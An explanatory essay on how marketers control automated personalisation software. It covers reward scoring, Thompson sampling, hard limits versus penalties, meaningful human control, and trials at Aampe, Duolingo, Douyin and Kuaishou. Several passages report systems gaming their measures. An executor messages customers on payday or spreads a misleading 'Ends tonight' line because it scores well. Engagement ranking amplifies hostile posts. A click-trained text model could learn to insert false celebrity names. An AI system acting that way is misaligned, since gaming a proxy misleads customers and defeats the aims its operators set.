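# Human control over automated personalisation: how results return to people and whether their guidance governs

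## What an automated personalisation system is, and what it means to control one

Automated personalisation is the use of software to choose which message, offer or advertisement each person receives. Companies use it in email, phone notifications, their own apps and paid advertising. Staff write the material and set the aims, but they do not pick who receives each item, and usually nobody reads a message between the software choosing it and the person receiving it.

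Take a delivery app with customers who have drifted away. A woman who ordered dinner every Friday in spring has not opened the app for six weeks. The company can send her a notification, an email or a text message. It can mention restaurants or groceries, with a discount or without one, this morning or on Friday at six. It can also leave her alone, which is sometimes the better choice, because a customer who tires of the messages may switch them off for good. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, describe an app of this kind, which faced that choice for roughly 8.8 million inactive customers. (All three work for Aampe, the company behind the software, so they are informed witnesses and also interested ones.)

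The older way of handling such a problem starts with segments. A *segment* is a group of customers who share traits or behaviour, such as everyone who ordered at least three times and then ordered nothing for a month. Staff define the segments, write a message for each, set a schedule, and improve the messages with A/B tests. In an *A/B test*, staff randomly send each person one of two versions, compare the outcomes, and send the better version to everybody. If version A brings back six people in a hundred and version B five, staff send A to the whole segment, including the people whom only B would have brought back. Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, attribute this to the coarseness of segments and to the labour of making every refinement by hand.

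An *executor* is software that chooses and carries out an action for each person without asking a human first. In the delivery app, staff supplied greetings, tones of voice and types of offer. The executor picked which of these to use in each message, along with the hour, frequency and channel. The appeal is that a little writing produces many possible actions. For example, if staff write five greetings, six selling points and four closing lines, the executor can assemble 120 messages from those fifteen short pieces. With three channels and 24 possible hours, it can choose among 8,640 actions for each customer each day.

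Whether anyone has read all 120 messages depends on the design. The software that Abboud and colleagues describe selects a combination and sends the closest message from a catalogue, so staff could in principle have read every message. The software that Jeunen and colleagues describe assembles each message from its parts, so staff may have read only the fifteen pieces.

### The loop

*Guidance* is everything people give the executor: goals, content, rules on who may receive what, and caps such as two messages a week. The messages and message parts people supply, along with the permitted channels and send times, form the *action library* from which the executor may choose. Some guidance is a *hard limit*, such as a ban on alcohol offers to minors. Code enforces hard limits before the executor chooses, so the executor cannot make an exception, however large the expected gain.

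The system takes in guidance and produces actions, and the customer's response returns by two routes. The quick route goes straight to the executor, which computes a number, the *reward*, from the customer's behaviour (an app opened, an order placed) and adjusts its next choices to try to raise it. The executor also occasionally tries an action that does not currently look best, in order to learn about it, which is called *exploration*. Because the choice is partly random, every action has a *propensity*, the probability with which the executor chose it for that person. Analysts need a record of the propensities to interpret the results later.

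The slow route takes results to people in a *segment report*, perhaps weekly or monthly. The report groups results by segment, such as students or customers who left after a late delivery. Segments used to determine what each customer received. Aampe's *AI Marketing Decision-Making Platform* advertises that its software no longer needs them for that, but people still need them to read the results, because nobody can read eight million individual histories.

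To know whether the executor achieves anything, a company also needs a *holdout*, a random group of customers whom the executor doesn't serve. The *lift* is the difference in outcome between the customers it serves and the holdout. In the delivery app, nine customers in ten were assigned to the executor and one in ten to the holdout, but the holdout still received the app's standard messages. The lift in that trial therefore compares the executor with the company's existing practice. It doesn't show how either would compare with sending no messages.

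The two routes run at very different speeds. Between one segment report and the next, the executor may have revised its choices for millions of customers under terms that staff last changed weeks earlier.

### What the suppliers claim

Marketers are uneasy about this arrangement. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* reports that people who buy advertising are not ready to give up control to AI agents. One worry is that an agent could spend a quarter's budget in a weekend. Suppliers give nearly the same answer to such concerns. Prebil (2025), a product marketing director at the email company Movable Ink, writes in *Striking a Balance Between Marketing & AI*, "Humans lead, AI executes." Iterable, which sells a comparable product, has marketers set goals and guardrails while the AI handles the "micro-decisions". Optimove's *AI Decisioning Is Not a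 Black Box* states, "The marketer owns the business logic." At Salesforce, marketers establish guidelines, approve messaging and set the direction, and agents then execute.

Prebil is the most specific of these about who does what in an email campaign:

| Matter | What staff do | What the software does for each recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Upload approved images; set expiry dates and rules on which may appear together | Picks the image |
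| Subject line | Accept, reject, change or add options | Drafts variants and picks one |
| Send time | Set the permitted days and hours | Picks the moment |
| Frequency | Set a cap | Adjusts the pace beneath the cap |

In every row of the table, staff set a range and the software chooses within it. This does divide the work, but "executes" is an odd word for the right-hand column. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and in their terms the software in the table both decides and executes. Prebil would probably agree, having compared the hundreds of decisions a team makes for a campaign with the millions an AI can make.

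The word "control" is harder to define. It can mean that a person approves each act, that a person is able to intervene, or that a person sets the terms on which the software acts. Suppose the lapsed Friday customer receives a discount offer at 21:40 on a Tuesday. Somebody approved the wording, but nobody approved sending the offer to this customer at that time. Staff could have prevented it by switching off the campaign or forbidding messages after nine, but they would have needed a reason, and no one knew about this particular message. They did, however, set the terms on which the software sent it.

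The suppliers' statements promise different kinds of control. Optimove's concerns the terms, namely budgets, eligibility, frequency caps, brand rules and the measure of success. Aampe's *Agentic Infrastructure* says customers can still add or remove messages, confine them to certain hours or stop sending altogether, which is intervention. Prebil's "Nothing sends without your sign-off" refers to approval of the list of subject lines, although it sounds like approval of each act. The software still decides who gets which subject line. Iterable asks for four capabilities. Accepting or rejecting a proposal is approval, overriding is intervention, and adjusting the inputs means changing the terms. The fourth, tracing the logic, is a way to find out whether any of the others is necessary.

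An article on Adobe's Experience League site goes further and says the marketer remains "in control of final decisions". This could mean the final decision about each customer, which no marketing department could make for an audience of millions, or the final say on goals and constraints, which is the same as Optimove's claim.

### Where the human stands

The human can have one of three roles. Under *prior approval*, a person approves each action before it happens. Under *supervision*, a person watches the executor and steps in when something looks wrong. Under *periodic review*, a person sets the goals and later inspects the totals. Iterable describes much the same range and suggests that a company should choose its place in it according to the stakes of the decision.

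*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reserves "human in the loop" for people who take an active part in the system's operation, "on the loop" for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and "out of the loop" for systems that run without direct intervention. A person "in command" determines what the system does at a high level. Marketers who review the system periodically are therefore out of the loop for any single message but, if they use their position to direct it, in command of the system as a whole.

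Suppliers seldom offer prior approval of individual messages because there are too many to check. The executor in the delivery app served about 7.9 million people. If each person got one message a week and a reviewer needed five seconds to check it, the checking would take 11,000 hours a week, or 275 people working full time. Staff can approve the action library, but not each use of it for each person.

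Supervision takes less human effort, but the degree of control it gives varies. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which the human can stop the machine but cannot otherwise affect the result. For example, a route planner that offers one route to accept or refuse leaves the driver with trivial monitoring, while one that offers several routes gives the driver a real choice. A marketer with only a dashboard and a stop button also has trivial monitoring, and can stop the system but cannot tell it to offer students fewer discounts. Chiodo and colleagues still consider the power to stop a crucial safeguard, though whether people at such a dashboard notice errors in time is a question for experiments.

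One company can occupy all three positions at once. Its staff may approve every new text, watch the hourly volume of messages, and look at results by segment once a month. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, warns for this reason that "in the loop" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which loop. It also uses "after the loop" for people whose only role is to review and give feedback once the operation is over, which describes the reader of a segment report fairly well.

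### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person's position relative to a weapon system does not determine whether they have meaningful control over it. An operator in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, while someone remote from the act can still control it. Their account builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people who act through machines and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, both of which they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

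A system satisfies *tracking* if it is responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means it would have behaved differently had those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, been different. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that writers in this field use "reasons" for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values alike, which suggests that the condition can apply even to a discount on noodles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves extend the idea to civilian life, including the abuse of personal data, and ask for less responsiveness from a commercial service robot than from one in healthcare.

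For example, staff at the delivery app learn of a hygiene scare at a restaurant chain and withdraw every message that mentions the chain. The executor stops sending those messages from its next choice onwards. When a customer complains about a missing order, the complaint reaches the executor as data, and a rule holds back cheerful offers until someone has dealt with it. This case meets the condition because the system's behaviour changed with both the staff's reasons and the facts.

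As an example of failure, suppose some customers stop ordering every month and return on payday without any prompting. The reward counts orders within a day of a message, so the executor learns to message these people on payday and earns a high reward. But the staff wanted to bring back people who would otherwise have stayed away, and the executor's choices are unrelated to that aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. In both cases, success on the measured task concealed the fault, so a high reward is poor evidence of tracking. Abboud and colleagues try to guard against the payday error by subtracting the change in behaviour among comparable customers who got no message.

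*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. A head of customer retention at the delivery app could meet this condition. She chose the reward, she has seen in trials that the executor sends more messages to people who respond to discounts, and she knows that she is responsible for answering complaints about it.

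The condition fails if different people hold these two kinds of understanding. For example, the supplier's engineers may know that the executor will keep pressing discounts on people who cannot resist them, but regard its use as the client's business. The client's marketers may accept responsibility for the messages, but believe that the frequency cap prevents this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Appointing an "owner" of the system would not close the gap. Kozlovski says of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 that picking out the safety driver or an engineer after the fact does not satisfy tracing; the responsible person needs the training and the practical means to act. How deep the understanding must go remains open, and Kozlovski says that whether knowledge of typical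 behaviour is enough depends on the context.

Manual marketing can fail this test as well. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, Jeunen and Wheeler (2025) studied a tax-filing app whose older system consisted of dozens of segment definitions, schedules and message variants. Staff had adjusted these over years without recording how or why. People had made every rule, but quite possibly nobody understood the whole system. Jeunen and Wheeler work for a supplier of the alternative, but their description will be familiar to anyone who has inherited such a system.

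Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A lender may want to push expensive loans on people already in debt, and its executor may do so reliably under a manager who knows exactly what is going on. In that case the lender has control and is to blame.

Kozlovski raises a different difficulty, which is that reasons do not always single out one course of action. The staff of the delivery app want customers back but also want to leave them in peace. A third message this week serves the first aim but works against the second, and the two aims do not determine which should prevail. The executor will still either send the message or withhold it. Even if staff never specified how many unwelcome messages an extra order is worth, the reward implies some trade-off between the two, possibly one that nobody chose.

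## How the system turns guidance into a message for each person

Staff at the delivery app want lapsed customers back, and the executor needs a number to raise. Abboud and colleagues describe how Aampe's commercial system, which serves about 150 million users, turns such a goal into a number and then into a message on someone's phone. A statistical model makes the choices. Language models help write the content but don't make the decisions, according to Aampe's *The Modern Approach*.

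For each message, the executor picks one option from each of several lists (a tone, an offer, an hour, a channel). Each pick depends on how the executor scored past messages.

### Scoring behaviour

Staff choose a goal event, such as an order. Orders are rare, and an executor that learned from orders alone would learn slowly. Abboud and colleagues therefore give every other event in the app's log a weight, according to how strongly it points to the goal:

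wₑ = ln [ P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal) ]

The top of the fraction is how often event e occurs in periods that lead to the goal, and the bottom is how often it occurs in periods that don't. Suppose customers view a restaurant's page in 60% of the periods with a purchase and 30% of those without. A page view scores ln 2, or 0.69. If they add something to the basket in 40% of the periods with a purchase and 5% of those without, that event scores ln 8, or 2.08, as much as three page views. An event that is equally common in both kinds of period scores zero, and one that is more common in periods without a purchase scores below zero.

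The outcome for a customer over some stretch of time is the sum over everything she did in it:

Y = Σ wₑ · wₜ

The second weight, wₜ, halves with every half-life that passes after the message. With a half-life of one day, an add-to-basket two days after the message counts as 0.52 instead of 2.08, and an order a week after the message counts for less than 1% of the same order placed immediately. A short half-life therefore favours messages that bring quick orders over messages that bring people back the following week.

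The logarithm makes adding reasonable. If the events were independent evidence, the sum would show by what factor they raise the odds of a purchase, and three page views together would raise them eightfold, as would one add-to-basket. But when a woman scrolls past three restaurants in one sitting, those events are hardly independent, so the sum overstates the evidence from busy browsing.

In the product, according to Aampe's manual, staff pick the target events and sort the others into positive, negative and irrelevant. Target events earn full points. The software gives other positive events partial credit according to how often they precede the target, and gives negative events, such as an unsubscription, negative rewards. Staff can review the individual scores before saving them, and a supplier's notice on the website of ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, says that a customer's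 data team can adjust the weights. People therefore choose an order as the goal, but the software works out from the log that three page views are worth one basket, and that value stands unless somebody reviews it and objects.

Staff can't choose just any goal, either. Wheeler, in *Choosing Target Events for Agentic Learning*, warns against events that follow a calendar. If a message goes out on 29 June and a subscription renews on 1 July, the renewal would have happened anyway, and an executor with that goal learns only when subscriptions renew. One-off events, such as linking a bank account, are a problem because a customer who has already done it looks the same as one who ignored the message. Wheeler recommends frequent events that can happen at any time, such as purchases. Retention is a business aim but not an event, so staff have to substitute something like opening the app. An aim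 whose results take a year to appear is hard to express to this kind of system.

### Estimating what the message changed

The woman who used to order on Fridays scored zero in the week before the message, since she hadn't opened the app. Suppose that in the week after it she views three restaurants and puts a meal in the basket. That scores 4.16, leaving aside the weights for time. She might have come back anyway, perhaps because it was payday. The executor therefore looks at similar customers who got no message, and subtracts their change from hers:

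ΔY = [Y(T, post) − Y(T, pre)] − [Y(C, post) − Y(C, pre)]

T is the customer who received the message, C is the group of similar customers who did not, and "pre" and "post" are equally long periods before and after the message. If the similar customers' scores rose from zero to 0.69 on average, the estimated effect is 4.16 − 0.69 = 3.47. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that without the message her score would have changed as theirs did.

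The customer most like her makes a fair comparison, but one person's week is mostly chance. Averaging over all customers gives a steadier result, though most of them may be nothing like her. Abboud and colleagues say the ideal is between the two, a set of nearest neighbours.

The executor can bias the comparison through its choice of whom to message. If it tends to message people who already show signs of returning, the unmessaged group will include more people who show no such signs, and the message will appear to cause returns that were already under way. Comparing people with similar recorded traits removes some of this bias, but probably not all of it.

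Aampe's descriptions of this step don't quite agree. In the manual, the executor compares a customer's events before and after the message. In *The Modern Approach*, it forecasts what she would have done without the message and compares that with what she did. Only the paper explicitly describes a comparison with other customers. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the message with purchases the customer made because she had just been paid, so a buyer has reason to ask which comparison the system uses.

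### Choosing by lottery

The executor then turns its estimate for each message it has sent into a success or a failure. Abboud and colleagues say they do this to keep the model interpretable. They don't state the dividing line, but zero would be the natural one. This step discards much information. The outcome score can include the value of an order, but an order for €80 and one for €8 may both count as one success.

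Every option on the message shares in the result. If the message had a warm tone and a grocery offer, the success counts for "warm" and also for "groceries". The executor then chooses among the options by *Thompson sampling*, a method that goes back to a paper by William Thompson in 1933. For each option it keeps a range of plausible success rates, with a probability attached to each. When it has to choose, it draws one rate at random from each option's range and takes the option with the highest draw. In symbols, for a customer in state x,

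draw ΔỸ(a) from P̂(ΔY | a, x) for every option a, then choose the a with the largest ΔỸ(a).

A message might have one of two tones, warm or brisk. Before there is any data, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for both. After s successes and f failures, the plausible success rates for a tone follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, a hump that narrows as the data grow. Suppose the executor has sent 100 messages in each tone, and 12 of the warm ones and 8 of the brisk ones succeeded. The warm tone then has a Beta(13, 89) distribution, with a mean of 12.7%, and the brisk tone has a Beta(9, 93) distribution, with a mean of 8.8%. The two distributions overlap considerably, and a random draw from each gives the warm tone the higher value about 82% of the time.

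The other 18% is exploration. It needs no separate step, because it follows from the overlap. With no data the split is 50 to 50, but if the same success rates held over 1,000 sends each, the brisk tone would win only once or twice in a thousand draws. If the true rates are 12% and 8%, sending the brisk tone 18 times in a hundred loses only about 0.7 successes per hundred messages. Those sends will correct the executor's estimate if the brisk tone was merely unlucky. An ordinary A/B test that stopped at this point and sent the winner to everybody would collect no more data on the brisk tone, so it could not correct the error.

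The figures 0.82 and 0.18 are propensities. The executor can compute them at the moment of choice, and it costs little to store them.

Thompson sampling, as described, has no exploration rate to set, so some of Aampe's advice is puzzling. Its manual on exploration tells customers to define a rate between 10% and 40%, depending on their tolerance for risk, but a page from Aampe (2025) says that there are "no fixed explore/exploit ratios". The manual also suggests that an executor which finds a combination with a 70% open rate might use it for 70% of messages. In Thompson sampling, the share depends instead on how probable it is that the option beats its rivals, so a tone with a 12% success rate can get 82% of the sends. The manual and the page could still both be accurate if the product puts a floor or ceiling on the shares that Thompson sampling produces. An older Adobe product did something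 similar, combining Thompson sampling with some traffic reserved for exploration. Marketers who set a rate of 10% ought to know whether it has any effect.

### Learning about one person from others

The example with two tones used 200 messages. A customer who receives two messages a week would need almost two years to get that many, and the system also has to learn about offers, hours and channels, so her own behaviour can't supply enough evidence. Abboud and colleagues therefore have the executor start from the results for similar users when it has no data for an option and a customer's state.

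*The Modern Approach*, by contrast, says that each customer has her own agent, which learns only from her behaviour. Wheeler made a similar claim but then accepted, in *Navigating User Contexts* (2025), a reader's objection that zero transfer between users would be impractical for most businesses. The manual argues that learning from each individual protects minorities from the habits of the majority. However, a new customer's first messages reflect what worked on people the system classes as similar to her, so this protection can only grow as her own record does.

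### From a set of picks to a message

The lottery runs separately in each list, which greatly reduces how much the executor has to learn. The fifteen pieces of text combine into 120 messages, but the executor needs only fifteen sets of figures. However, it may miss how parts work together. A joke might do well beside a restaurant offer and badly beside an apology for a late delivery. An executor that keeps one figure for "humorous" averages the two results, unless the customer's state includes the late delivery.

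The executor then looks for the closest message in the catalogue that this customer is eligible to receive. Suppose it has picked a warm tone and a grocery offer, but the only warm messages she may receive are about restaurants. It might send a warm restaurant message or a neutral grocery one. Which is closer depends on how similarity is measured, which Abboud and colleagues don't specify.

Eligibility rules act as hard limits at this step. Because of matching, several sets of picks can lead to the same message, so the message's propensity is the sum of the propensities of all those sets. A log that holds only the winning draw in each list would not be enough to calculate this sum.

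### Who sets what

| Step | People set | The software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The goal event; which events are bad or irrelevant | The weights of the remaining events |
| Weighing by time | The half-life | How much each event counts |
| Estimating the effect | The length of the windows; how to pick similar customers | The estimate for each message |
| Choosing | The options and their labels | The range of success rates for each option, and the draw |
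| Matching | The catalogue; who may receive what | The closest permitted message |

"People" in this table covers both the marketers, who write the options and choose the goal, and whoever tunes the half-life and the windows. Abboud and colleagues don't say whether the person tuning these settings works for the supplier or the customer. A marketer who doesn't know that the half-life exists can't know that her system is discounting next week's orders.

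The executor uses the marketer's labels, such as "convenience" or "luxury", to determine which messages to treat as the same kind. Merging two labels can erase what the system has learned about a customer. Aampe's *Managing (Agentic) Expectations* shows how this happens with a simplified account, in which activity after messages with a label counts as success and activity before them as failure, so a label that changes nothing sits at 50%. Suppose a customer has 30 successes and 20 failures for "ease of use", and 8 successes and 18 failures for "luxury", which is evidence that she likes the first and dislikes the second. If staff merge the labels, the totals become 38 successes and 38 failures. The executor then has more evidence for a single label, but that evidence suggests she is indifferent to it.

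### The three-week trial

Abboud and colleagues tested the system for three weeks on 6.4 million users of an app that offers rides, food delivery and other services. Both groups received the app's standard notifications. One group also received notifications from the executor, which in addition personalised some of the messages inside the app. The trial covered four features of the app. For three of them the goal was a transaction, and for the fourth it was opening an account. "Intent" means steps towards the goal, such as adding an item to the basket. The 99% confidence intervals were:

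| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Account opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (percentage points) | +0.70 to +0.83 | +1.76 to +1.92 | +1.30 to +1.44 | +2.37 to +2.45 |
| Goal reached (percentage points) | +0.42 to +0.48 | +0.30 to +0.36 | +0.07 to +0.13 | +0.21 to +0.25 |
| Value of transactions (relative) | +14.12% to +22.62% | +25.35% to +43.39% | −0.31% to +22.55% | not applicable |

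For the first feature, this means 42 to 48 more users in every 10,000 completed a transaction. Across millions of users, that amounts to many more transactions. Ten of the eleven intervals lie entirely above zero. The exception is the interval for transaction value with the third feature, so it is unclear from the trial whether that value rose at all.

The cause of the gains is less clear. The executor's notifications came on top of the standard ones, so treated users got more messages as well as better-chosen ones, and a company can send more messages without an executor. Separating the two effects would have required a third group that received the same number of extra messages, picked at random from the catalogue.

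The comparison raises another doubt. Randomisation makes two groups alike, as long as the analysis compares everyone in one with everyone in the other. Abboud and colleagues instead paired users who had received at least one message with users in the control group who had not, matching them on their estimated chance of receiving one. But the executor partly determines who receives a message, and so does the user, who may have switched notifications off. Matching corrects only for differences that the app recorded. If the people who received messages were also keener in ways the app hadn't recorded, that keenness explains some of the gain attributed to the executor. The narrow intervals don't address this problem, because they account only for chance.

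The published results also leave out the costs. They say nothing about how many people unsubscribed or turned off notifications, and three weeks is a short time for irritation to build up. (Jeunen and colleagues later followed the same system for eleven months.)

The trial at the tax-filing app comes closer to a fair test. Jeunen and Wheeler split 6.4 million users equally between the executor and the existing campaigns for two months, with the same eligibility rules for both. Allowing for exposure, the executor's messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions than the standard ones. Jeunen and Wheeler say that lower volume doesn't explain this, since message frequency was stable in the executor's group. But a stable frequency could still be lower than the other group's, and they give no counts. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit the system with "more engagement from fewer total interventions".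 Sending fewer messages may be what a good executor should do, but staff could have tried that with the old system too. The executor's group filed their tax returns earlier, but the other group had caught up by the deadline.

### Systems built elsewhere

Duolingo, the language-learning app, built an earlier system of this kind to choose the template for a practice reminder. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes it. A *bandit* is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns what each is worth only by trying it. Thompson sampling is one way to run a bandit. In a "sleeping" bandit, some options are unavailable at times. In a "recovering" one, as *Recovering Bandits* (2019) defines it, the value of an option depends on how long ago the program last used it. This suits reminders, because a joke that worked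 on Monday may not work again until some time has passed. The formulas of Abboud and colleagues have no separate term for the time since a message was last used, though the customer's state could include recent messages.

Duolingo reported 0.5% more daily active users and 2% better retention of new users than what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. Outsiders can check the work because Duolingo Research released the data on 200 million reminders over 35 days, including the template used and whether the user responded within two hours.

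A recent system from ByteDance takes a different route. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe the software that handles notifications on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, which has over a billion users. It decides whether to send a notification now and when to consider the next one. Its reward puts an explicit price on annoyance:

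R = Σ (r⁺ − λ · r⁻)

Here r⁺ stands for good outcomes, such as the user becoming active, and r⁻ for bad ones, such as the user switching notifications off. The number λ sets how much a bad outcome counts against a good one. Engineers train the model on many values of λ so they can change it later without retraining. A manager could see this trade-off in a single number and challenge it, whereas Aampe's system spreads it over dozens of event weights. The range of λ is also open to challenge. It runs from 0 to 1 in training, so if each outcome counts as one, a user switching notifications off can never outweigh a user becoming active.

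A number that people can set is useful only if the system responds to it. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on a model that learns from over six months of logs and takes as an input the total reward it should aim for, which has λ built into it. They compared the waiting times it planned when the target was low and when it was high. In a standard design, the ratio of the two stayed around 1.0, so the target had no steady effect on the plan, because the many details about each user outweighed it. When they changed the design so that the target multiplies those details instead of being placed beside them, the ratio settled at about 1.8.

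Douyin's engineers don't rely on the reward alone. They also use fixed rules that block a notification for some minutes after the last one or after the user has been active on the app. In a 14-day randomised test, the system raised active days by 0.28% compared with the previous system, and 1.9% fewer users switched notifications off. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the 0.28% increase is hard to judge. They also report that fewer users received more than 30 notifications a day and more received a moderate number, which they define as one to twenty.

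## Setting goals and limits that express what people want

Douyin's engineers treat annoyance as a penalty that they weigh against other goals, but they also keep fixed rules that always apply. Staff face the same choice between a trade-off and a fixed rule for almost everything they want from an executor, whether they are setting the reward, the content, the eligibility rules or the limits on frequency and spending.

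### The reward

Staff can use the reward to express what they want more of and how much of one thing they would give up for another, but it doesn't bind the executor in any single case.

As with retention, the executor often cannot count the real aim. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* similarly points out that the broad aim of keeping users entertained does not help a social media platform decide which post to show a particular user at a particular moment. Platforms therefore count a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the aim, such as clicks or replies.

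A system can improve on a proxy measure while failing to achieve its actual aim. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the team collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

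The tweets the algorithm selected were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Yet the algorithm was working by the company's own measure, because randomised experiments at Twitter had shown that it made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did.

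Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may also have shown participants more of what they already agreed with. Survey answers are also a proxy for what people want, and people may give the answer that sounds better.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. The study compared the values each person professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People's professed values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation +0.30) but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation with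 the values the algorithm promoted was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (+0.04).

Epstein and colleagues attribute this to replies. People often reply to posts they dislike, and X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted "like". Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but if every other reaction counted as much as a like, a 27-fold weight would give replies about two thirds of the weighted total. If they are right, one badly chosen weight caused much of the problem, but they have not tested this mechanism causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

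The delivery app could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose opening the app earns points because people who opened it in the past often went on to order. A message reading "There is a change to your account" will make many people open the app out of worry rather than hunger, but each opening earns the same points. Comparing them with similar customers who got no message doesn't help, because the message did cause the openings. The event weights came from a log in which nobody was sending messages like this.

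### Penalties and hard limits

One remedy is a penalty like Douyin's λ, but the executor will pay it whenever the expected reward is large enough.

Suppose customers of the delivery app can tick a box asking for no alcohol offers. Staff can respect this request with a penalty of p points or with a hard limit. Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a, and let v(a) be 1 if the action goes against the request and 0 otherwise.

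Penalty: choose the a with the largest r(a) − p · v(a).

Hard limit: choose the a with the largest r(a) among those with v(a) = 0.

In this example, p is 2 points and the only alternative is to send nothing, which earns zero. All three customers below have ticked the box.

| Customer's history | Expected reward of a wine offer | After the penalty | Under a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought wine once | 0.5 | −1.5, stays unsent | Not available |
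| Bought wine monthly | 1.5 | −0.5, stays unsent | Not available |
| Bought wine every Friday | 3.5 | +1.5, goes out | Not available |

The penalty protects the customers who need it least, because the offer still goes to the person who used to buy wine every week and may well have ticked the box for that reason. Raising the penalty to 4 stops this offer, but one with an expected reward of 5 would still go out.

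Thompson sampling makes the penalty even less reliable at preventing offers, because the executor acts on a random draw rather than its average estimate. If the draws for the monthly buyer follow a bell curve centred on 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of them exceed 2, and she gets the offer too in those cases.

A penalty works better than a hard limit when the concern is a matter of degree. Staff might accept that a third message in a week will irritate customers a little if it brings in enough orders, and a hard limit can't express that trade-off. A hard limit also applies regardless of circumstances, so a limit of two messages a week will block a warning about an undeclared allergen unless somebody has exempted safety notices.

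### Approving parts and approving messages

Abboud and colleagues leave the texts to marketing and product teams because this gives staff direct control over wording and because language models make things up. Staff have less control if they have approved only the separate parts of each message, not the whole.

Suppose staff approve 20 parts: five greetings, eight offers, four lines that set the tone and three closing lines. These make 5 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 480 messages, and nobody has read any of them. One offer, "20% off groceries", runs all month. One closing line, "Ends tonight", was written for a one-day sale on pizza. Both are accurate where they were meant to be used, but a customer who reads them in the same message would wrongly conclude that the grocery discount expires at midnight.

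The executor can make such a message much more common than one in 480. If false deadlines bring in orders, the executor records successes for the line "Ends tonight". Because it scores closing lines separately from offers, it will then add that line to other offers too.

With 480 messages, the simplest way to know what the company may send is to read them all. At 15 seconds each, this takes a reasonable two hours. But if staff double every list, there are 7,680 messages and reading them takes 32 hours. Checking pairs of parts is faster. The original 20 parts form 143 pairs from different lists, and most of the problems are probably in the 24 pairs of an offer with a closing line. If only the pizza sale ends tonight, forbidding the closing line that says so beside the other seven offers removes 140 messages and leaves 340. Checking pairs will miss some errors, because a message can be misleading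 only when three parts come together, or only when a customer opens it the next morning.

Advertising agencies have the same problem with volume. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), the head of one agency says a client's request for 300 pieces of advertising material grew to 1,000 once his team planned five concepts for each of four types of customer.

### When a model writes the text

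On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, staff can write a few thousand notifications a day, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe in *PushGen* how the company uses language models to write the notifications instead. One model describes a video in words, using its frames, speech and title. Another, trained on more than 70,000 past notifications, turns the description into several candidate texts in set styles such as suspense or practical advice. A third, the reward model, predicts which candidate will get more clicks.

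To train the reward model, engineers sent different texts for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which text did better. The model correctly predicts the better text in about 74% of pairs. In a live test, the new texts replaced 85% of the notifications sent, and the click rate on those notifications rose by 14%. The number of people using the app each day rose by 0.067%.

People at Kuaishou set the styles, the measure of success and the standard for training examples (for instance, a click rate above 0.6% and a rate of negative feedback below 1%). They can't approve the text itself at that stage, because the model hasn't written it yet. Bie and colleagues describe no step at which a person reads the finished text, and they report no rate of factual errors.

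Bie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which would have trained the writing model directly to score well on the reward model. But users click more readily on the names of pop idols and on specific numbers, and a writing model trained on clicks can learn to insert these whether or not they appear in the video. Bie and colleagues call this unacceptable, so they used the reward model only to select among finished candidates.

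This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The reward model compares two texts without access to the video, so it can't check whether either is true. A candidate that wrongly names a celebrity will probably win. A later system at Kuaishou, *PushDualGen* (2026), uses a single model to pick the video and sometimes write the text. It handles about 100,000 requests a second, so only software could check the text before it goes out.

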